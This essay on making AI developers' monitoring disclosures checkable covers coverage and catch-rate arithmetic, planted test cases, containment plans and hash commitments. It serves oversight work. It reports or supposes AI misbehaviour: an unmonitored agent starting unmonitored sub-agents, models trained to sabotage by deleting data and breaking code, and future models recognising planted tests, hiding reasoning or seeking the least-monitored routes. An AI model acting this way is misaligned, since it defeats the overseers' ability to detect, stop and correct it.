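Consider an imaginary developer whose agents carried out 1,000,000 runs in September. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Its monitoring examined 900,000 of them, so coverage was 90 percent. Staff planted 300 cases of misbehaviour in the examined runs, and the monitor flagged 240, a catch rate of 80 percent. If misbehaviour is equally common in examined and unexamined runs, monitoring flags 72 percent of it:

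0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

The other 28 percent consists of 10 percentage points that nobody examined and 18 that the monitor examined but failed to flag. As the table shows, the company would gain more here from a better monitor than from wider coverage.

| Invented case | Coverage | Catch rate | Misbehaviour flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Every run examined | 100% | 80% | 80% |
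| Perfect monitor | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 200,000 unlogged runs added to the total | 75% | 80% | 60% |

The last row is the most worrying because a company that counts its runs from its own monitoring logs leaves out every run it failed to log. If it failed to log another 200,000 runs, true coverage would be 900,000 out of 1,200,000, or 75 percent, but the company would still publish 90 percent in good faith.

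According to ai.rud.is, outdated instructions led an unmonitored agent on Anthropic's sensitive cluster to start sub-agents that were also unmonitored. A company can guard against leaving such agents out of its denominator by taking that figure from a separate source, such as the billing records for its computing power.

A disclosure also needs to give the false-alarm rate alongside the catch rate, because a monitor could catch all misbehaviour by flagging every run, but its alerts would be useless. If the imaginary monitor flags 1 percent of the runs it examines, staff receive 9,000 alerts a month, or about 300 a day, and will miss some real cases among them. If they act correctly on 90 percent of the true alerts, the share of misbehaviour that is dealt with falls from 72 to 65 percent.

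The number of planted cases matters as much as the result. Suppose that the monitor flags every planted case. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

A monitor that catches all 30 cases a company plants could still miss almost one case in ten, because the upper limit on its miss rate is 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. If it catches all of 300 planted cases, the limit is about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answers.

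The number of planted cases also matters when the catch rate is below 100 percent. If the developer had planted only 30 cases and flagged 24, the catch rate would again be 80 percent, but its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 61 to 92 percent. The share of all misbehaviour flagged could be anywhere from 55 to 83 percent. With 240 flagged out of 300, the interval for the catch rate narrows to about 75 to 84 percent, and the range for the overall share to about 68 to 76 percent.

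These calculations treat each planted case as an independent trial, but staff might write ten scenarios and run 30 slight variations of each. If the monitor responds the same way to every variation of a scenario, the 300 tests provide only as much information as ten, and a perfect result would still allow a miss rate of 26 percent. A company should therefore publish the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of tests.

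### Why planted cases may be easier to catch

Even a large, carefully counted set of planted cases measures only how well a monitor flags planted cases. The people who write the cases often know how the monitor works and share its builders' ideas about what misbehaviour looks like. An outsider may think of something else, as METR's and Redwood's staff did when they found new weaknesses at Anthropic and OpenAI.

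Staff may also plant cases evenly across the examined runs. The resulting catch rate is an average, but a model evading detection would act where it was least likely to be caught.

Developers also have to get a model to misbehave in the first place. Staff can instruct or train it to do so, but the result may be cruder than real misbehavior. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Proves It Can Catch AI Saboteurs* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work by deleting data, breaking code and giving employees unhelpful answers. They then put the models through Anthropic's usual pre-deployment audit, which caught all three with human help, though the automated auditor working alone found only one.

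The researchers called these models "overt saboteurs", and a model that sabotaged only a few important tasks would presumably have been harder to find. The experiment also included only three models, and by the formula above, catching all three is compatible with a miss rate of 63 percent. It tested an audit before deployment, not the monitoring of everyday work, but it is still a reason to be cautious about fully automated monitoring.

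Planted cases may be harder to catch than real ones. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged a larger share of sabotage conversations selected for stealth than of some shorter synthetic examples. A catch rate measured on planted cases can therefore be too low as well as too high, and readers need a description of the cases to judge which is more likely.

A company could make the figure more trustworthy by letting an outside auditor write some of the test cases and keep them secret from the monitoring team. It could also replay real incidents through the monitor, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 case. A miss on a real incident is more informative than many successes on easy examples. But there are few real incidents to replay, and developers quickly adapt their monitors to the known ones.

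Employee reports provide another check on the seeded tests. Suppose staff at the imaginary developer independently notice ten real cases of misbehaviour in examined runs. If the monitor had already flagged eight of them, the planted cases were probably about as hard to detect as real ones. If it had flagged only four, the planted cases were probably too easy. Employees tend to notice the obvious cases, so this comparison is also likely to overstate how well the monitor works.

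### What to disclose, and to whom

Charnock and colleagues sort the information that developers should disclose about internal models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They would start with four questions:

- What concerning behaviour does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
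- What safety mitigations are in place?
- What proportion of changes to its training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

Only the last question requires a number. A developer could answer the other three with several pages of stated practices that no outsider could check.

The table below builds on their list, adding the figures needed for the arithmetic and more detail about containment, where Guidelight found the companies weak. It follows the principle of tiered disclosure.

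| Item | What the public sees | What the auditor or regulator sees | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in scope | Number of internal models, including unreleased ones, and any uses left out | Full inventory of models, accounts and computing clusters | Compare the inventory with billing records |
| Coverage | Overall rate and lowest rate on any route | Rate for every route | Recount from the raw logs |
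| Catch rate | Planted cases, distinct scenarios, cases flagged, false-alarm rate | The cases themselves and the results for each type | Plant new cases |
| Response time | Typical and slowest time from the harmful action to the last copy stopping | Times of each alert, decision and shutdown | Compare with records that the agents cannot edit |
| Gated actions | Types of action that need approval, and whether a person or a monitor approves | Approval records, including refusals | Attempt a gated action in a supervised trial |
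| Exceptions granted | Number in force and how long the oldest has lasted | Reason, approver and expiry date for each | Search for unmonitored activity missing from the list |
| Containment plan | That it exists, its date, the general triggers, and who can stop and restart an agent | The full plan | Interview on-call staff and compare the plan with its published hash |
| Drill results | Date, time taken and whether staff met the limit | Scenario, full timeline and weaknesses found | Choose the scenario and time the response |
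| Incidents and near misses | Number at each level of severity, with short accounts | Every case that staff considered, including those left out | Sample alerts that staff dismissed |

Some of these figures, such as response time, can mislead even when they are accurate. A company could measure response time from when staff read an alert to when they shut down the first copy of a model. The table's measure runs from the agent's action to the shutdown of the last copy, so it would include the extra days that OpenAI needed in July to find another version still running. The slowest time matters because a median can hide it. If nine drills take 40 minutes and a tenth takes nine hours, the median is still 40 minutes.

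Charnock and colleagues considered asking developers how many concurrent internal deployments they have, but gave this lower priority than asking how the models are used, how autonomous they are and how the company monitors them. An inventory of deployments deserves higher priority for anyone checking whether a disclosure covers all of them, because without it there is no reliable total. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the burden of reporting to come at the start, when a developer has to compile an inventory and set up its procedures. If a developer found this very difficult, that would suggest weaknesses in its control of its systems.

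The table counts exceptions because a rule with many exceptions may protect very little. An exception is permission to run an agent without a control that normally applies, as OpenAI did in its July hacking test. With a count, readers would have known that such exceptions existed, but not that this one was dangerous. If each exception had an expiry date, someone would have to reconsider it.

### Triggers and authority

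RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. The think tank also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Both points favour triggers that staff can observe early, such as:

- an agent using a password or other credential that nobody gave it
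- an agent reaching the internet from an environment that should be offline
- a monitor that stops reporting

"Loss of control" would be a poor trigger by comparison, because staff would have to agree it had happened before they could act. A trigger fixed in advance would have left less to the judgement of OpenAI's on-call staff in June.

The plan should also make stopping easier than restarting. Anyone on call could be allowed to stop an agent, while only a senior person outside the project could let it resume. Mistakenly letting an agent continue could do much more harm, including to people outside the company, than a mistaken stop, which wastes some computing time and annoys the team. The company could publish these roles and the general triggers but withhold the exact thresholds, because an agent that knew them might stay just below them.

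### Checking incidents and near misses

Of the summer's hacking failures, Anthropic's became public only because the company chose to disclose them, but the others first became public through Hugging Face and a journalist. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, therefore go too far in writing that voluntary disclosure is the only reason the public knows about these failures. But near misses seldom have an outside victim or a visible trace, so the public depends almost completely on the company to disclose them.

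An auditor can partly make up for this by examining a random sample of the alerts that staff dismissed. With a large enough sample, the auditor could estimate how often staff wrongly dismiss an alert. The sample could easily miss the rarest and most serious mistakes, so the auditor should also read every dismissed alert above a certain severity.

Automated tools could make such work less intrusive. Scher proposes that an AI system screen a company's code and research records and pass on only the findings that bear on compliance, which would keep trade secrets from human inspectors. The same approach could work for agents' logs. But Scher notes that inspectors would need to confirm that the right review happens every time and that the reviewing system is not sabotaging it. A person would still have to read a sample of the original records.

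Charnock and colleagues want the whole report, not only benchmark scores, after every significant change in internal use or every 90 days. The 90-day deadline is easier to enforce because a missing report is obvious, while the other condition depends on the developer noticing and admitting that a change was significant. To save work, a developer could base the public version on the confidential summaries it already sends to California.

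### Proving that nobody rewrote the plan

By publishing a cryptographic hash of its containment plan, a company can keep the plan confidential and still prove later that it did not rewrite it after an incident. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but any change to the file gives a very different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. There is no known practical way to reconstruct a long document from its hash or to create a different document with the same hash.

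The company would go through these steps:

1. It finishes the plan and adds a long random string to the file.
2. It calculates the hash and publishes it somewhere it cannot later edit, such as a regulator's website, with the date.
3. It keeps the exact file.
4. After an incident or at a yearly review, it gives the file to an auditor, who calculates the hash again and compares the two.

If they match, the plan existed in exactly that form by the date on which the company published the hash.

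The random string prevents guessing, which would be practical for a single confidential number but not for a 30-page plan. If a company published a hash of its coverage figure alone, anyone could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

Hashes would also be useful for redacted reports. The contents page of Anthropic's February risk report lists one appendix only as redacted. For the April update, Anthropic made the redacted text available to its technical employees, promised it to some external reviewers, and planned to ask all the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. If the company had published a hash of the full text, reviewers could confirm that they had all received the same version. Years later, a Californian investigator could use the hash to check the unredacted copy that the law requires companies to keep.

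A plan can match its published hash and still be useless, contain false figures, or have gone unread by the staff. A company could also publish the hashes of five different plans and, after an incident, produce whichever made it look best. It should therefore number each version, state which one is in force, and give the auditor all of them.

A hash mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, because opening an old file in new software and saving it again can change the hash without changing a word. If the company refuses to hand over the file, readers can't work out its contents from the hash, though they could reasonably draw their own conclusions from the refusal.

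### A vague sentence made checkable

Take the August 31 claim by Anthropic to monitor "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". Here is how a developer could make a checkable claim on the same subject. The name and all the figures are invented, and the numbers are those of the imaginary developer above:

> In September 2026, our offline monitoring examined 900,000 of the 1,000,000 agent runs on our internal systems, or 90 percent. The total comes from billing records and includes unreleased models. It excludes hacking evaluations, which we monitor live and report separately. The lowest coverage on any route was 40 percent. Staff outside the monitoring team planted 300 cases of misbehaviour, based on 60 scenarios, in the examined runs. The monitor flagged 240 of them, along with 1 percent of ordinary runs. Jane Doe, our head of security, is responsible for these figures. The coverage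 claim is false if the logs contain fewer than 900,000 examined runs or the billing records contain more than 1,000,000 runs in total. An outside auditor has access to both sets of records and can publish its own count without our approval.

This is much longer than the original, but a company could print it in a small box. It doesn't identify the route with 40 percent coverage or promise anything about October, so the security and liability objections barely apply to it.

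Anthropic could probably supply much of this already. The harder parts would be a total from an independent source and an auditor who could publish a different number.

The new version could also look worse than the old one. "Most" sounds fairly reassuring, while the new version shows that one run in ten went unexamined and that the monitor missed 60 planted cases. A company that publishes these figures when its rivals don't may be at a disadvantage, which is a good reason for a regulator to require them from every developer.

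### What would remain uncheckable

Some facts cannot be established later if nobody recorded them at the time. Even an auditor with complete access could not determine what the unmonitored agent on Anthropic's sensitive cluster meant to delete. Better logging would help only with future cases.

An outsider can time how quickly staff stop an agent in a drill, but can't tell from that whether they would stop it as readily the day before an important launch, with senior managers asking them to wait. An auditor could be more confident that they would if records of past decisions showed that staff had stopped valuable work several times without being punished.

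Motives are even harder to check, because an auditor can count how often a model misbehaved without learning whether it has hidden goals. The field has no settled way to measure this, so Cotra thinks talk of verifying and auditing companies' claims puts "the cart before the horse". She adds that no company has yet made public claims that cover all the important questions about losing control.

Cotra is right about the questions that matter most, and a company could pass every check in the table while its models had hidden, dangerous goals. The simpler facts are still worth checking. Whatever a model's goals are, it matters whether staff can stop every copy within an hour, and researchers investigating those goals will need complete logs. The greater danger is that companies will concentrate on whatever is easiest to count. Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that developers could treat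 a proposed standard as a ceiling.

The largest gap is how a more capable future model would behave. Statistical confidence from 300 seeded tests applies only to the models and kinds of misbehaviour tested. A more capable successor might recognise the planted cases, plan without writing its reasoning down, or find the least monitored routes. Any of these could make the 72 percent figure far too high without changing the company's published numbers. Cotra adds that even the next few months are hard to forecast with confidence, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve their own successors will suddenly become much more capable.

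In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic extends its argument only to models with similar capabilities and risk profiles, which is a sensible partial answer. Someone still has to decide what counts as similar, and a model that scores only slightly higher on a benchmark could be much better at deceiving. A developer could reduce this problem by giving each claim an expiry date and withdrawing it early if a new model exceeds a stated score on certain tests. It could also promise to repeat the seeded tests and the shutdown drill before giving the new model the old one's access, and an auditor could check whether it had done so.
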